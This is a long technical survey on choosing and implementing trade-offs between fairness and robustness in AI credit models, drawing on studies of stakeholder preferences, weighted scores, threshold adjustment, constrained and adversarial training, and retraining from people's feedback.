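Short preference profiles require the least effort from people. THEMIS 5.0, another European project on trustworthy AI, is developing a "Persona Analyser". According to CORDIS's *Human-centered Trustworthiness Optimisation in Hybrid Decision Support*, it matches users to behavioural and ethical profiles based on workshops, and a separate component supports the trade-offs. Ruston McAleer and Borotis report that users wanted a plain summary with details on demand, so the tool might show a researcher that she prioritises fairness over robustness.

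Such a summary may not be enough to choose a model. P scores higher than Q only when fairness gets less than about 0.43 of the weight. If "fairness over robustness" means that fairness gets more than half the weight, Q scores higher. But either model could score higher under "robustness over fairness", because fairness could still get more than 0.43.

Profiles also predict some people's choices better than others'. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) used written profiles to predict whether people would share personal data. The predictions were over 95% accurate for some people and under 40% for others. They worked well for people with firm rules, such as never sharing fingerprints or other biometrics, and badly for people who shared something in one situation and withheld it in a similar one. Describing someone as "neutral" did little to help predict their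 decisions.

### What people choose when they set the standard

In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) let people without AI expertise make the decisions that experts usually make. They recruited 30 people in Glasgow and analysed the answers of 26, leaving out four who cared about which information the model should use to judge whether someone could afford a loan, not about how its results differed between groups. The model used 20 features, or pieces of information about each person, to rate their credit as good or bad. Participants chose the features on which the model should not discriminate, ranked them, picked a metric for each and set the most unfairness they would accept. They could then revise their ranking. A session took nearly two hours.

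Experts who use this dataset often check only age, gender and whether someone is a foreign worker. Participants chose about six features each, and 19 of the 20 between them. Fifteen included whether the applicant had given a telephone number, which some thought should have no bearing on a loan.

Twenty of the 26 participants used different metrics for different features. They most often chose counterfactual fairness, in 31 of 128 pairings of a feature with a metric. In another 28 pairings, they wanted a metric of their own, usually a combination of existing ones. None of them chose equal approval rates, the metric that makes Q look fairer than P.

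Participants' limits were strict. Those who chose equalized odds (equal true-positive and false-positive rates) for foreign workers accepted an average difference of 3.2%, compared with the 10% or 20% that experts often allow. Only five people made that choice, so the average is rough. The bank would also struggle to check such a limit, because its true-positive gap has a margin of error of about 8 points, and a model with no gap could appear to fail.

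Ten of the 26 participants changed their priorities by the end. Most moved a single feature up or down, but one replaced credit history with age. The researchers had just told them that metrics can conflict and invited them to reconsider, which probably encouraged some of the changes. Still, the bank would have recorded different wishes if it had stopped after the first task. Most of the 26 were under 30 and had university degrees, so their particular choices may not be typical of borrowers.

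Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, went further and let 18 people build their own fairness criteria. Participants first described fairness in their own words. They then saw eight existing metrics as examples and used a prototype to turn their ideas into rules a computer could check. The researchers wrote code on the spot for ideas the prototype could not handle.

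| Type of criterion | Number |
|---|---|
| An existing metric | 15 |
| A combination of existing metrics | 8 |
| A new metric for the model's results | 6 |
| A rule about how the model uses information | 18 |
| Total | 47 |

Ten of the 18 rules, the largest category, banned certain features from training altogether. One participant wanted credit history to count most and gender and age not at all. A dashboard that only compares results would not show bans on features. Such bans are easy to verify but do not guarantee equal results.

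Most participants accepted between 0% and 20% unfairness. When they had several criteria, some required the model to pass all of them, while others required only a certain number or only the most important ones. Each of the eight combinations of metrics required the model to pass every metric in it, which may be impossible when the metrics conflict. The researchers helped participants structure their ideas, so the study does not show that applicants could write usable criteria alone.

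### Weights and single trust scores

A single trust score compresses several properties into one number. The usual method is a weighted sum:

score = *w* × fairness + (1 − *w*) × robustness

The weight *w* runs from 0 to 1. P and Q tie when Q's extra fairness exactly offsets its lost robustness, so 0.16*w* = 0.12(1 − *w*), which gives *w* ≈ 0.43.

| | P | Q | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.685 | 0.705 | Q |
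| Fairness weight of 0.40 | 0.688 | 0.680 | P |
| Equal weights, fairness rescaled | 0.750 | 0.740 | P |

The last row uses the same models and weights as the first. Suppose both models approve 60% of group A, while P approves 40% of group B and Q approves 50%. The selection-rate ratio gives fairness scores of 0.67 for P and 0.83 for Q. If a sensor instead subtracts the difference between the approval rates from 1, the scores become 0.80 and 0.90. Q's lead in fairness shrinks from 0.16 to 0.10, which no longer makes up for its lower robustness. So when a stakeholder asks for "equal weights", the balance still depends on the scale used for each score.

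A weighted sum can also favour a model that nobody wants. If 60% of applicants would repay, a model that approves everyone scores 1 for fairness. It scores 0.60 for robustness, because 60% of its decisions are correct and no attack can change them. With equal weights its total is 0.80, which is higher than the totals for P and Q. The total leaves out the cost of bad loans, so the bank would have to add that cost as another property or set a limit on it.

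*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) objects to plain averages because they ignore what users care about. It proposes drawing thousands of random sets of weights and finding the model with the highest weighted sum for each. A model's trust score is the percentage of draws it wins. If every value of *w* is equally likely, Q scores 57% and P scores 43%. Users who care more about robustness can make high robustness weights more likely, and if they are sure of that preference, they can make the draws cluster more tightly.

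Steinle tested the method on published scores for language models. In one example with fixed weights, GPT-4 narrowly beat GPT-3.5 when the three robustness measures had 60% of the weight. With more weight on avoiding toxic language, Llama-2 won by more than eight points. Sampling the weights at random shows how much a ranking depends on them, which a plain average does not show. Somebody still has to decide which weights are likely, and the random draws do not represent the views of actual stakeholders.

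The method also gives no credit for finishing a close second. In one set of 21 models, Ernie had the second-highest plain average but a sampled score of 0.0%, because it almost never came first.

The scores also depend on which models are compared. Suppose the technicians add a variant of Q with 0.85 for fairness and 0.55 for robustness. It wins 40% of the draws, and Q's share falls to 17%. P's trust score stays at 43% but is now the highest, although most of the sampled weights favour Q over P. Steinle acknowledges this dependence and suggests that GPT-3.5 may have taken wins from GPT-4 in the same way.

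He also argues that a model that never ranks first under any weighting would not be any user's best choice, even if it is on the trade-off curve, but this holds only for people who trade properties at a constant rate. A compromise model, R, scores 0.74 for fairness and 0.63 for robustness and never ranks first, whatever the weight. But if someone insists on at least 0.70 for fairness and 0.60 for robustness, R is the only one of P, Q and R that qualifies.

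Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, found a similar problem with ranking organisations. Two of them had earlier published a five-level scale of how maturely companies use AI in software engineering. After 18 interviews with senior practitioners, the team replaced it with eight separate scales and warned that a higher level is not always better, because the same level could be healthy in one company and harmful in another.

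### Why the balance has to be reset

Re-tuning is sometimes needed because the world changes. Suppose a recession lowers group B's repayment rate from 50% to 40%, while the bank's current model, its error rates and everyone's idea of fairness stay the same. The model now approves 140 of group B's 400 applicants instead of 160, so the selection-rate ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.58. Precision in group B also falls, from 81% to 74%.

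A new attack can have a similar effect. If brokers find a way to forge employment records, and this lowers P's robustness from 0.70 to 0.55 but leaves Q's at 0.58, Q becomes better on both properties. The bank can then switch to Q without asking anyone to reconsider their priorities.

Other causes are changes in what people want or require. A new law might require a selection-rate ratio of at least 0.80, a legal benchmark that Luo and colleagues mention. P would then be unlawful, however much weight the bank gave to robustness. Or a fraud scandal might lead the bank's managers to lower the weight on fairness from 0.50 to 0.40. P would then overtake Q, even though every figure on the dashboard stayed the same.

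A new use can change both how a model performs and what people require of it. Ruston McAleer and Borotis report that in the THEMIS workshops, clinicians stressed high overall accuracy, journalists worried about differences between languages, and port operators wanted models that stay stable as conditions change. If the bank started using its loan model for small businesses, it would meet different applicants and different frauds, and business owners might have their own idea of which differences are unfair. The bank would have to repeat its measurements and ask people again what they require.

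These causes call for different responses. After a change in the world, the bank should keep its standard, measure again and repair the model if it can. Lowering the standard to match the new figures would hide the harm. When people's wishes change, the old measurements are still correct, but the bank needs to find out whether the new wish is settled and whether the person who holds it has authority to change the balance.

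People can also plan for changes in the world. One participant in *EARN Fairness* wanted to compare true-positive rates if most applicants had good credit and false-positive rates if most had bad credit. In Luo and colleagues' study of 18 people, one participant tied the acceptable level of unfairness to the distribution of credit scores. Under rules like these, a recession could change the metric or the limit even if nobody's views changed.

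A change of mind is harder to recognise because it can look like noise. If a manager's answers imply a fairness weight of 0.45 one week and 0.41 the next, the preferred model switches from Q to P, even though the manager may only have been tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that AI should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue or inattention, and that telling them apart requires asking people for their reasons. The bank could repeat its questions after a few weeks and re-tune only if the new answer persists and the manager can explain it.

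Waggoner proposes updating the weights continually, using a rule that combines technical results with stakeholders' feedback and limits how fast the weights move, which would prevent sudden swings. But if both signals move the same weight, the bank may be unable to tell afterwards whether stakeholders' priorities changed or the model's performance did. Logging the two signals separately would be safer.

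### When stakeholders disagree

The simplest way to settle a disagreement over weights is to average them. If applicants' representatives want a fairness weight of 0.6 and the fraud team wants 0.2, the average is 0.4 and the bank chooses P. If the applicants' view counts double, the average rises to 0.47 and the bank chooses Q. Waggoner's formula gives each group an explicit multiplier, so anyone can see who has more say. Averaging also works with thousands of people. However, a large group can outweigh the people who bear most of the harm, and if a prejudice is common, the average will reflect it.

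Discussion might do better because people can learn from one another, but all three teams that met to agree on metrics in *EARN Fairness* had difficulty. The first narrowed the options by majority vote until it split three against three. The second insisted on unanimity and reached a deadlock because nobody changed their mind after hearing the others. In the third, two people dominated the debate.

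All three teams reached agreement by combining a group metric with an individual one. Two teams put the group metric first, and one member suggested using the individual metric to reconsider applicants who complained. The third team put the individual metric first. Similar people looking at the same model therefore agreed on different standards depending on their team. With only 17 people negotiating, the study cannot show how often this would happen, but the difference is a reason not to treat one workshop's verdict as the public's.

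Minimum standards protect people who would lose out under an average. If applicants insist on at least 0.70 for fairness and the fraud team on at least 0.60 for robustness, both can accept R. Minimums also fit the way laws work, and nobody has to agree on weights. But each minimum lets a group block any model that falls short of it. If applicants demand 0.80 and the fraud team 0.65, none of the three models qualifies. Participants in both of Luo's studies set strict limits, which makes such a stalemate likely.

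Separate models would let people with different values each get what they want. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, start from the view that AI should adapt to the value systems of different users. Some evidence suggests that one model for everybody fits individuals poorly. Keswani and colleagues found that a model trained on all participants' kidney decisions predicted each person's choices less well than models trained on that person alone. However, the shared model was also of a different type and learned from a smaller share of each person's answers, so combining people's decisions may not explain all of the difference.

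This solution works when one person's choice has little effect on others. A journalist and a port operator can use different models without conflict. Loan applicants can't each choose the model that assesses them, because they would pick whichever one approved them. If the bank assigned the models, two people with identical finances could receive different decisions, and the bank would have to justify that difference as well.

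The remaining option is to give the decision to a responsible authority, such as a committee at the bank or a regulator. It can decide when negotiation fails, apply one standard to everyone and answer for the result. *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) sketches how an organisation could record these decisions. In its example of a hiring system, the team writes each concern into a requirement and names who is responsible. A legal expert approves the documents, and the human-resources department defines how the system ranks candidates. The framework also treats regulators as stakeholders, so that new legal duties enter the same record. The researchers have not yet tested it in practice.

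An authority may have interests of its own. A bank's committee has a financial reason to care more about fraud than about good applicants whom the model rejects, and those applicants are not present when it decides. The committee should have to work within legal minimums, hear from applicants before it chooses, and publish its weights, scales and reasons. Applicants could then challenge the choice itself, and a later committee could check whether the facts behind it still hold.

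## How a chosen balance is put into a model

After a bank's committee chooses a balance, technicians have to produce a model with that balance. If the committee later changes its mind, the technicians may need to alter only two numbers or train dozens of new models.

### Moving the threshold for each group

The cheapest method leaves the model alone and changes the score that an applicant needs for approval. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, set out the usual procedure for equalising approval rates. It needs a model that estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, some applicants held back from training, everyone's group, and the largest difference in approval rates that the bank will accept. With 60% of the applicants in group A and 40% in group B, the thresholds are:

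- group A: 0.5 + *t* ÷ (2 × 0.6)
- group B: 0.5 − *t* ÷ (2 × 0.4)

At *t* = 0, both groups need a 50% chance of repaying, which gives the highest accuracy. As *t* rises, approvals fall in group A and rise in group B. A computer can repeatedly halve the range of possible values to quickly find the smallest *t* that brings the difference within the limit.

Suppose the bank accepts a difference of 5 percentage points, and the search finds *t* = 0.04. Group A's threshold becomes 53.3% and group B's becomes 45%. In group A, 30 people have scores between the old threshold and the new one, and 16 of them would repay. In group B, 40 people do, and 19 of them would repay.

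| | Same threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, A and B | 60%, 40% | 55%, 50% |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| True-positive rate, A and B | 80%, 65% | 76%, 74.5% |
| False-positive rate, A and B | 20%, 15% | 13%, 25.5% |
| Precision, A and B | 89%, 81% | 92%, 75% |
| Accuracy | 78.0% | 77.6% |

After the change, the model makes four fewer correct recommendations per thousand, and the true-positive gap almost closes. But people in group B who would not repay are now much more likely to get a loan than their counterparts in group A, and the gap in precision has more than doubled. The bank makes three more good loans and seven more bad ones. If it earns one unit on each repaid loan and loses six on each default, it is 39 units worse off.

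Changing the setting takes almost no computing time. In Sakata and Fukuchi's tests on about 200,000 photographs of faces, finding new thresholds took about 0.05 seconds.

The model's ranking of applicants limits the method. If the model is bad at telling which applicants in group B will repay, a lower threshold lets in more of both those who will and those who won't, without improving the ranking. Sakata and Fukuchi cite a 2017 proof that adjusting a finished model cannot always reach the best possible accuracy when error rates have to be equal.

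The legal difficulty is more serious for a bank. An applicant in group A with a 52% chance of repaying is now rejected, while one in group B with a 46% chance is approved, solely because of their group. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, among other things, so separate thresholds for men and women would invite a claim of direct discrimination. For employment tests, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly bans different cut-off scores by race or sex. EU law also forbids less favourable treatment by ethnic origin in access to services, but lets countries take some measures that compensate for a disadvantage.

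Separate thresholds also raise a data protection problem. A bank that sets thresholds by ethnic origin needs to know the origin of every new applicant for as long as it uses those thresholds, but Article 4a of the AI Act requires it to delete such data once it has corrected the bias.

### Choosing among models already trained

Technicians can instead train many models in advance and let the committee pick one. *ManyFairHPO*, the procedure in *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework for Complex Fairness Objective Landscapes* (2024), does this in three stages. First, a search program trains models with many different settings and keeps those on the trade-off curve for accuracy and several fairness metrics, without weighting any of them. People then examine how the metrics conflict, decide which ones matter and identify the risks. Finally, they select a model.

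The order matters because people often can't say how much fairness they want until they know what they would have to give up for it. A committee that had insisted on equal approval rates might relent after learning that every model in the collection with equal rates also has a large gap in precision.

If the requirements change, the bank can switch to a stored model that meets the new ones, and only has to train more if none does. With a large collection, though, the bank can easily pick a model that did well in the test only by chance. The bank's true-positive gap has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If 20 models all had a true gap of 10 points and their measurement errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would typically be about 3 points. The bank can guard against this by testing the chosen model again on applicants whose data it didn't use to make the choice.

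### Training under a fairness constraint

A model can also learn the balance during training. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, give the common way of adding fairness:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × fairness gap

The weight λ sets how much the gap counts in the total. Suppose one loan model has a prediction loss of 0.50 and a gap of 0.20, and another has a loss of 0.53 and a gap of 0.05. Their totals are equal when λ is 0.2. Training favours the more accurate model below that weight and the fairer one above it.

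The committee could not be expected to choose a weight of 0.2, because the number has no meaning outside the calculation. Technicians have to try several weights and measure what each produces. A constraint is easier to state. The committee can ask for the most accurate model whose approval rates differ by no more than 5 points, and the training software then has to find the weight that achieves this.

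Either version can meet its target in training and still miss it in use. One reason is that new applicants differ from past ones. Another is that the software usually compares the groups' average scores rather than their approval rates, because it needs a quantity that changes smoothly as the model changes, and approvals jump when a score crosses the threshold. Suppose half of group A scores 90% and the other half 10%, while everyone in group B scores 49%. The averages are 50% and 49%, a gap of one percentage point, but with a threshold of 50% the bank approves half of group A and nobody in group B.

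Hitting a particular point on the trade-off curve is also difficult. In *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the randomness of training and the huge number of values it adjusts. Their method lets the user state a preferred ratio between fairness and accuracy. It steadies training by averaging the fairness signal over successive steps and adjusting only the parts of the model that matter most. They tested it on hate speech detection and occupation classification.

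Each new setting requires training the model again. In Sakata and Fukuchi's tests, two methods of this kind took 37 and 76 minutes per setting on the face photographs, but about a minute on the COMPAS data about defendants, which resembles a bank's loan records much more closely. Computing time is therefore a good reason to avoid retraining a large image or language model, but a poor one for a loan model, since testing and approving the new version would take the bank far longer. The advantage of retraining is that the bank needs to know people's groups only during training, so it can apply the same rule to every applicant.

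### Adversarial training with a weight on robustness

Robustness can enter the training loss in the same way. The best-known formula is TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). Training minimises the average, over all examples, of:

*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + β × max *L*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x′*))

The model *f* makes a prediction from the input *x*, whose correct answer is *y*. *L* measures how far apart its two arguments are. The maximum covers every altered input *x′* within a distance ε of *x*. The left-hand term is the ordinary error, and the right-hand term is the largest change in the prediction that an attacker could cause.

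The right-hand term compares two predictions and does not use the correct answer. A model that gives every applicant a 60% chance of repaying scores perfectly on it, since no change to the form affects the prediction. The weight β sets how much this stability matters relative to being right. With β = 0, attacks play no part in training, and a very large β pushes the model towards giving everyone the same prediction. On a standard set of small photographs, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered ordinary accuracy from about 89% to 85% and raised accuracy under attack from about 49% to 57%.

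β is easy to confuse with ε, which sets the size of the changes that the model should withstand. A bank that worries about applicants overstating their income by 5% would express that through ε. It would also have to tell the software which entries can change, because an applicant can misstate an income more easily than a repayment record held by another bank.

For each batch of examples, the software searches for the most harmful alterations, usually in several small steps, and then adjusts the model. The search makes training several times slower, and training has to start again for each new β. The protection also covers only the kind of change used in training. A model trained to withstand small errors in income may have no protection against a falsified employer.

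A bank that wants both fairness and robustness can add a penalty for each to the prediction loss, but then it has two weights to set. Trying every combination of ten values for each weight would mean training 100 models.

### The blind spot of weighted sums

Even 100 models might not include the right one. Suppose three loan models are possible, with scores for fairness and robustness of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). If fairness has weight *w* and robustness has 1 − *w*, their weighted sums are *w*, 1 − *w* and 0.4. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is always at least 0.5, so the third model never has the highest sum. Yet it is on the trade-off curve, because neither other model beats it on both properties, and it may be the only one a bank could use.

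Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* that some of the best trade-offs cannot be reached with any set of weights, and that a small change of weight can make the result jump from one extreme to the other. Both happen wherever the trade-off curve bends inwards. A technician who kept adjusting the weights could easily conclude that no compromise existed.

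Setting a minimum of 0.35 on each property selects the compromise at once. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (Yang, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule, which is to maximise one property subject to a minimum for each of the others. Technicians can reach every point on the curve by changing the minimums. They still have to check for ties, since two models can be equally accurate while one is fairer.

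People who prefer weights can use a different formula, the Chebyshev function, which scores a model by its weakest property relative to what the weights ask for:

score = the smaller of fairness ÷ *w* and robustness ÷ (1 − *w*)

Take the bank's models P (0.67 for fairness, 0.70 for robustness), Q (0.83 and 0.58) and R (0.74 and 0.63). R never wins with a weighted sum. With the Chebyshev function, each of them can win:

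| Fairness weight | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.34 | 1.16 | 1.26 | P |
| 0.54 | 1.24 | 1.26 | 1.37 | R |
| 0.60 | 1.12 | 1.38 | 1.23 | Q |

The bank could also try to fill the gap by assigning each applicant at random to the (1, 0) model or the (0, 1) model. The average scores would both be 0.5, better than the compromise on both measures. But half of the applicants would face a completely unfair model, and the other half would face one that any fraudster could deceive.

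### Interactive optimisation

Minimums and weights require people to express what they want in numbers. Interactive optimisation works out the numbers from simpler answers during the search for a model. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes a method from 1971 in which people saw a compromise and said which goal they would relax. In NIMBUS, a later method, people sort the goals into those to improve, those to keep and those that may get worse.

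The method of Ozaki and colleagues shows how a modern version works:

1. The system trains a few models with different settings, measures them, and estimates how the settings affect each property.
2. It shows the person two sets of results and asks which is better. The person can also name the property that most needs to improve.
3. It updates its estimate of the person's weights, allowing for the chance that the answer was a mistake.
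4. It picks the setting that it expects to please the person most, given what it still doesn't know about the models and about the person.
5. It trains and measures that model, then repeats the process.

A few answers can greatly narrow the range of a person's possible weights. Suppose a committee member follows the Chebyshev function without knowing it. If she prefers Q to P, her fairness weight must be above about 0.54. If she then prefers R to Q, it must be below about 0.56. The system can then search for models near R, such as one that scores 0.76 for fairness and 0.62 for robustness. In practice, it would treat each answer as evidence of her weight rather than proof.

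The system can ask its questions before training, because they can be about results that no model has yet produced. Yang and colleagues draw an imaginary trade-off curve between privacy and accuracy and ask the person to mark the best point on it. Each mark rules out every other point on the curve, whereas comparing two results rules out only one. In their tests with simulated users, this method took fewer questions than comparing pairs.

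Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, had ten people compare pairs of systems for diagnosing breast cancer. Each person saw how many correct and incorrect diagnoses each system made per 100 patients, and chose the system they would want their doctor to use. The program asked up to four questions per round, then halved the range of possible weights. It stopped when the range was narrower than 0.05, which takes five rounds, or up to 20 questions.

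The participants then judged 15 random pairs. The learned weights predicted between 73% and 100% of each person's choices, and at least 87% for nine of the ten. The weights varied widely between people. One person treated a correctly identified cancer as about 1.8 times as important as a correctly cleared healthy patient, while two treated it as about 31 times as important. When asked directly, none of the participants could say with full confidence how much worse a missed cancer was than a false alarm, so the comparisons provided information that the direct question had not.

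The figure of 87% is less impressive than it sounds, because some random pairs are easy. If one system is better in almost every way, nearly any weights will predict the choice. Ali and colleagues also had no simpler method to compare theirs with. Their task involved only one weight, and they set the balance by moving a threshold, so the program never had to train a new model. Learning people's preferences about more properties takes more questions. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), which covered six aspects of a transplant policy, a program needed 17 to 74 questions to learn what each person wanted.

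Giovanelli, Tornede and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Hyperparameter Optimization in Multi-Objective Problems via Preference Learning*, tested the complete loop, including training new models, with simulated users and the goals of accuracy and low energy use. Each user compared 28 pairs of trade-off curves, and the program then searched for settings that would produce the kind of curve the user preferred. The researchers compared this with an ordinary search aimed at one of four standard measures of a good curve. The interactive search did as well or better in 11 of the 16 combinations of user and measure. Its advantage came almost entirely from cases in which the ordinary search aimed at the wrong measure, so a user who already knew which measure to choose gained little from making the comparisons.

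Simulated users are also easier to learn from than people. These simulated users applied a fixed formula to every pair, whereas the participants in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study sometimes contradicted themselves. Interactive methods have been tested far more on simulated users than on people with a stake in the outcome.

The search can also fail in ways that the person would not notice. Ip, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) warn in *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* that a search led by preferences may return a model when a nearby one is better on every property. To prevent this, they make small changes to each promising model that improve all the properties together, until no more such changes are possible. Assuming the wrong form for people's preferences also harms the search. When Ozaki and colleagues gave their simulated users preferences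 that did not fit the Chebyshev function, a more flexible formula did better, but it may need more answers from users.

Some newer systems replace the structured questions with conversation. Ceyhan's ParetoChat uses a language model to turn a request such as "fairer than the last one, but no less robust" into weights or minimums, which it passes to ordinary optimisation software. Ceyhan, who works at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, tested it on assigning orders to couriers. It needed to examine fewer solutions than older interactive methods did, but the quality of its solutions was less consistent. It also sometimes mistranslated requests, so it shows the user the numbers it has chosen. Committee members who need the translation will find it harder to spot an error in those numbers than members who could have set them themselves.

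At the bank, the experts who apply feedback would probably run the search. Flores lists tools they could use, such as Optuna and Ray Tune, which try out settings automatically. In VisEvol, a dashboard Chatzimparmpas describes, an expert steers the search by hand, deciding how many new models to create by combining the settings of good models and how many by changing those settings at random.

### Models that people can adjust while using them

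Each new balance in an interactive search may require another round of training. Researchers have tried to avoid this by training one model for many balances and choosing among them afterwards.

Dosovitskiy and Djolonga introduced the general method, loss-conditional training, in *You Only Train Once* (2020). The weight λ becomes an extra input to the model. The software repeatedly draws a random λ during training and adjusts the model to reduce the loss with that weight. A small additional network turns λ into numbers that scale and shift the model's internal signals. After training, a user enters a λ and the model behaves roughly as if it had been trained for that weight alone.

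In the same year, Haotao Wang and colleagues applied the idea to robustness in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*. Their model takes the weight on robustness as an input, so its user can choose more accuracy when attacks are unlikely and more protection when they are likely. They found that ordinary and altered images have such different statistics that the model has to normalise them separately.

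Han and colleagues use a simpler design for fairness. Their method, YODO, trains two complete sets of model weights, ω₁ for accuracy and ω₂ for fairness. The user picks a value of α between 0 and 1, and the model in use is a mixture:

weights in use = (1 − α) × ω₁ + α × ω₂

If postcode had a weight of 0.4 in the accurate version of a loan model and 0 in the fair one, it would have a weight of 0.3 at α = 0.25. Mixing two separately trained models usually produces a bad model, because the two may have solved the task in incompatible ways. YODO avoids this by drawing a random α for each batch of training data and training the mixture itself, so that every mixture between the two versions works.

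On four census datasets, training YODO took 36% longer on average than training one ordinary model, and the trained model needed twice the memory. On one dataset, YODO took 4.25 seconds to train and an ordinary model took 3.53, so training 100 ordinary models with different settings would have taken about 353 seconds. In most comparisons, YODO's trade-off curve matched the curve from 20 separately trained models. On some data, YODO was also more accurate than a model trained for accuracy alone.

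*Post-Training Fairness Control* (2026) trained recommendation systems to offer five levels of fairness. Its method, Cofair, took about twice as long for each pass through the data as the fastest alternative, but needed about a fifth as many passes. With one type of recommender, its total training time works out at about a quarter of the quickest rival's for films and about half for music.

Sakata and Fukuchi compared loss-conditional training with retraining and with moved thresholds. They also tested their own method, which trains a model so that moving its thresholds later will cost less accuracy. When a bank relaxes a strict fairness limit, the decisions that can recover the most accuracy are those about people whose scores lie close to the strictest thresholds. Their training gathers borderline cases there, so that even a small relaxation helps. These are the results for the face photographs,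 where the trade-off score measures the quality of ten settings together and a higher score is better:

| Method | Training time | Time for a new setting | Trade-off score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining (EPO) | 4,580 s | 4,580 s | 0.77 |
| Retraining (FairBiNN) | 2,240 s | 2,240 s | 0.69 |
| Ordinary training, then moved thresholds | 1,780 s | 0.05 s | 0.73 |
| Loss-conditional training | 1,770 s | none | 0.61 |
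| Sakata and Fukuchi's method | 2,980 s | 0.05 s | 0.82 |

Loss-conditional training had the lowest score on all four datasets in the study. Model size is one likely reason, since Dosovitskiy and Djolonga had found that such a model may need to be about twice as wide to match models trained for a single weight. Sakata and Fukuchi's method beat ordinary threshold-moving on all four datasets, although FairBiNN scored higher than theirs on two. Their method handles only two groups and two outcomes, and does not yet cover equal error rates. It also uses separate thresholds for each group, so the bank would get a better trade-off but still have the legal problem. YODO does not need an applicant's group when it makes a decision, which may matter more to a lender than a difference of a few hundredths in the trade-off score.

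An adjustable setting covers only the properties and definitions used in training. If the law began to require equal true-positive rates, a model with a dial for approval rates would have to be retrained. The numbers on the dial also have no fixed meaning. Moving α from 0 to 0.5 might close most of the gap or hardly any of it, so technicians have to measure the model at every setting the bank intends to use.

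Language models can be adjusted in similar ways. In *Rewarded Soups* (2023), Ramé and colleagues trained copies of one model for different goals, then averaged their weights in whatever proportion a user wanted. Averaging works because the copies start from the same model and stay similar, so it becomes less reliable as further training makes them more different. In *SteerLM* (2023), Dong and colleagues instead trained a model on answers labelled with scores for qualities such as helpfulness and humour, so that a user could request particular scores along with the question. This approach, called conditioning, doesn't require several trained copies, but it depends on the model following the requested scores.

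## What happened when people's feedback was used to retrain models

In interactive optimisation, people compare whole models, but applicants and loan officers mostly see single decisions and would naturally complain that a particular decision was unfair. Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, tested whether a model can learn from such complaints. In two studies, they asked people recruited online, mostly without experience of AI, to review loan decisions, then retrained the model on their responses.

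### From a complaint to a new model

Both studies used public records from the lender Home Credit. The model used 49 features of each application to predict whether the applicant would have trouble repaying, and approved or rejected the loan accordingly. Participants could mark a decision unfair or change how much a feature should count.

Suppose the bank's model rejects a self-employed applicant, and a participant marks the rejection unfair. The software adds the application to the training data with the label "approve" and retrains the model. The new model is more likely to approve similar applicants, including people the participant never saw. The other labels in the data record who had trouble repaying, but this one records the participant's opinion that the applicant deserved a loan. A model trained on both kinds of label no longer predicts repayment alone, which is one reason to expect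 its measured accuracy to fall.

Participants moved a slider to change a feature's weight. The weights have to add up to 1, so the software rescaled them after each change. If four features have weights of 0.25 and a participant doubles the weight on income, the total becomes 1.25. Rescaling gives income 0.40 and the others 0.20 each, so the participant has also weakened three features without meaning to. The weights also affected decisions only indirectly. The model came from XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, and the weights affect which features XGBoost is likely to consider as it builds the trees, so halving the weight on car ownership doesn't necessarily halve its influence.

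### Feedback from people who could not see its effects

In the first study, 58 participants spent 20 minutes with 1,000 applications and chose which ones to judge. All marked decisions as fair or unfair, and 49 also changed weights. Taka and colleagues retrained the model only afterwards. They pooled all the feedback, tried three ways of using it, and tested each new model on 30,000 other applications.

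| | Before | Fair and unfair labels | Unfair labels only | Labels and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 66.1% | 65.0% | 65.5% |
| Selection-rate ratio, gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Selection-rate ratio, marital status | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Selection-rate ratio, age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| True-positive gap, gender | 14 points | 13 | 14 | 13 |
| True-positive gap, marital status | 23 points | 21 | 19 | 19 |
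| True-positive gap, age | 39 points | 38 | 38 | 38 |

Accuracy fell by 0.7% to 2.5% of its starting value, which means about 5 to 16 more wrong decisions per thousand applicants. On average, the selection-rate ratio improved by about 2% and the true-positive gap by about 7%. These percentages are also relative to the starting values, so most of the absolute changes are tiny. The ratio for age rose by 0.01 and remained far below the legal benchmark of 0.80. Only the true-positive gap for marital status shrank by as much as 4 points.

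The improvements may not all come from the participants' judgement. If people mostly objected to rejections, the flipped labels would make the model more likely to approve everyone, which alone can raise the selection-rate ratio. If the bank's approval rates rose from 40% and 60% to 50% and 70%, the ratio would go from 0.67 to 0.71 while the difference between the groups stayed at 20 points. A useful comparison would be a model retrained after flipping as many approvals and as many rejections as the participants did, but at random.

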